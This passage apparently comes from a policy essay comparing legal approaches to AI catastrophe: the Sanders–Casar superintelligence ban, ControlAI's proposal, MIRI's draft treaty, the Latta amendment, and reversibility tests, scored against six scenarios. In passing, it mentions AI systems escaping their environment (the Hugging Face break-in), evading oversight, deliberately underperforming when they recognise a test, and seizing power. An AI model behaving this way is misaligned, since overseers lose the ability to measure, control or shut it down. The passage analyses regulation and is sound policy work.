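Testers can look for all of these, and most of them would plausibly matter in a takeover, but the list is broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the traits. The sponsors claim in their own release that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable,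 but Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The objection is sound on the wording alone, although a court might read "automate" to mean doing all AI research without people. The wording on deception looks even broader, since read literally, it would cover a poker program that bluffs.

Casar has answered that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause does apply only to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, but the objection concerns the ban on precursor traits. His better answer may be that he wants to stop some of what companies are doing now. In the September 23 release he said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".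 In November he suggested a "skinny bill" against that practice alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. A narrower bill would be easier to defend, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. The present bill uses the term once without defining it.

The breadth is more serious because of the penalties. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, for reckless as well as intentional violations, and a company could lose its legal existence. Courts tend to require clear wording in laws that carry prison terms. A recklessness requirement helps somewhat, because the government would have to show that the defendant knew of the risk and went ahead anyway, but an engineer can't consciously disregard a limit if nobody can tell where it is.

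A different weakness of the pause is that it could last for years without anyone voting to extend it, even though the bill describes it as temporary. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Those conditions might not be met for years if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders or Congress didn't fund the department.

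Current employees of AI companies are among the bill's supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of current development is an existential catastrophe. According to Common Dreams, Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill and asked for a more measured approach. The bill is unlikely to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when it would lapse.

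### A British proposal and a draft treaty

In Britain the most developed proposal comes from ControlAI, a London campaign group. Its report *A Narrow Path* (2024) calls for governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Like Sanders and Casar's proposal, it also includes bans on nearer-term capabilities, in this case on AI systems that can break out of their environment and on those that improve other AI systems at machine speed. The 20-year term addresses one objection to a permanent ban, that it might deprive humanity of a far better future, although a later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which stops short of a ban.

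The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a model treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips. It would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. An inspector could enforce the computing limit without deciding whether a system was superintelligent, whereas a court applying the Sanders–Casar bill would have to decide that. But the limit would forbid many harmless models. The institute's researchers acknowledge that it would also stop working if someone found a way to build dangerous systems with less computing.

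Sanders and Casar would direct the United States to seek agreements of this kind. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Their objection is reasonable, since a ban that stops only American companies would do little about a superintelligence built elsewhere.

### The Latta amendment

A capability test can be broad without sending anyone to prison. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an addition to a larger House bill that would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. The text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Its definition of a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" has no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It is enough that AI has the potential to do one of several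 things:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, where this is reasonably likely to have a significant effect on security, the economy or public health;
- "substantially reduce the ability" of developers, users or governments to oversee, control or shut down the AI;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of these.

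The list also covers theft and misuse of AI by certain foreign countries, and weaknesses that would let outsiders steal or tamper with a model.

The wording on oversight is the most useful of these. It covers the government's ability to control AI as well as the developer's, and it lists deception and evasion only as examples ("including through"), so neither is necessary. Case E, in which people hand over decisions until they can't take them back, arguably fits, because a ministry that no longer knows how to work without its AI systems has lost much of its practical ability to shut them down. The agents at Hugging Face also meet the definition easily.

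The amendment lets two or more companies share information about these risks, or agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing, but it imposes no safety duty. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for safety, and the government could ask a court to stop an agreement it thought was a cover for anticompetitive conduct.

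The definition can be this broad because the consequences are mild. If a company wrongly decides that a small flaw is a covered risk, two competitors exchange a few unnecessary documents. If the same wording could send someone to prison, it would have all the problems of the Sanders–Casar list. A planning duty falls between these in severity, and Latta's wording would probably work for one, because a company can describe how its model might weaken oversight without first proving that it will.

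Any rule about capabilities also needs someone to measure them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would set up mandatory federal testing within 90 days of becoming law. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. A model may not show a capability it has because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it recognized the test and underperformed on purpose. A law that clears a model whenever tests find no dangerous capability will therefore sometimes clear a dangerous model.

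### Naming the outcome

Sanders compared a superintelligence agreement to the arms control that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The preamble to their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives as a reason that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind". The operative part bans ground-launched missiles based on their range, between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, which an inspector can measure.

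An AI statute could do the same by naming extinction in its purpose clause or findings. This would create no duty, but it could help a judge decide whether "material" includes a very small chance of an enormous disaster. It is the least demanding of the options here, and its effect would be small. Naming the outcome can do little by itself. For example, the export controls in Sanders's data center moratorium bill refer to "existential risks", according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, but a developer wouldn't have to assess them.

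A legislature could go further and name the outcome in a planning duty:

> A developer shall assess, and report to the regulator, how its model could contribute to the death of all human beings, or to a lasting loss of people's ability to change how they are governed, however unlikely either outcome is.

As under SB 53, the government could enforce this without proving that a model endangered anyone. The words "however unlikely" remove the problem with "material". A company that built a system capable of winning power peacefully would have to consider that possibility too.

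Companies required to report on extinction risk might repeat the same paragraph every year, stating that the risk is remote. Requiring a probability would make the paragraph look more serious but not necessarily more informative, since experts disagree widely and companies would have a strong incentive to choose a low number. Independent verifiers could reject reports that gave no reasons, but even then the duty might change little beyond what companies write.

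A ban on the outcome would be much harder to apply. A law that prohibited any model with a chance of contributing to extinction would prohibit nearly all of them, because nobody can show that the chance is zero. If the law prohibited only unreasonable risks, a court would have to estimate the probability with no past human extinction to base it on. This is why the Sanders–Casar bill needs its list of precursors, and why that list is the bill's most controversial part, rather than the reference to humanity's destruction.

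### Testing for reversibility

Irreversibility would shrink the law if it were an extra condition, so the test is more useful as an alternative to the thresholds. A harm would then count if it killed more than 50 people or if people couldn't undo it. The alternative might cover:

> damage to society, or a loss of human control over AI systems or public institutions, from which people could not realistically recover within 50 years

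Of existing texts, the reversibility criterion in the EU's code of practice comes closest to covering these outcomes. It is attractive because it directly addresses permanent loss. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, describes a possible "point of no return" after which humanity could never regain control of AI systems. A death toll would not identify that point.

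The difficulty is that someone has to recognize the point before reaching it. Engineers can practice finding and stopping every running copy of a single system, but no such drill exists for a whole economy or government. A regulator could require engineers to stop every copy within a fixed time. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this time should start when the system escapes, not when its developer finds out, because people can't begin to regain control while they think they still have it.

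### The six cases

The table applies one version of each strategy to the six cases. It uses the FRONTIER Act's definition for deaths and dollars, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, including its precursor list, for capability, the planning duty above for the named outcome, and the 50-year clause above for reversibility. The assumption, as before, is that a frontier model contributed materially to what happened.

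| Case | Deaths and dollars | Capability | Named outcome | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an attack kills 60 people | Partly covered: a nerve agent or cyber weapon counts, a truck bomb doesn't | Partly covered: help with weapons design is a precursor trait, help with a truck bomb isn't | Not covered | Not covered: society recovers |
| B: an engineered pandemic kills everyone | Partly covered: a small chance may not be "material", and a laboratory leak may not involve a weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered |
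| C: civilization collapses, half of humanity dies and the survivors rebuild | Partly covered: the collapse needs a listed cause and a single incident | Partly covered: the model may have none of the banned traits if the collapse began with ordinary failures | Not covered: humanity survives and governs itself again | Partly covered: it depends on whether rebuilding takes more than 50 years |
| D: an AI system or small group takes power for good and few people die | Partly covered: it needs more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses, as well as a listed cause | Covered: the system's obedience doesn't matter | Covered | Covered |
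| E: people hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back | Not covered | Partly covered: the ban would keep out the most capable systems, but many weaker ones could have the same effect | Partly covered: the outcome fits, but each developer sees only its own share | Partly covered: the loss is lasting, but each step looks reversible when people take it |
| F: humanity lives in comfort and gives up a far better future | Not covered | Not covered: a model needs none of the banned traits to recommend the arrangement | Not covered: people still govern themselves | Not covered: nothing is damaged, and voters could end the arrangement |
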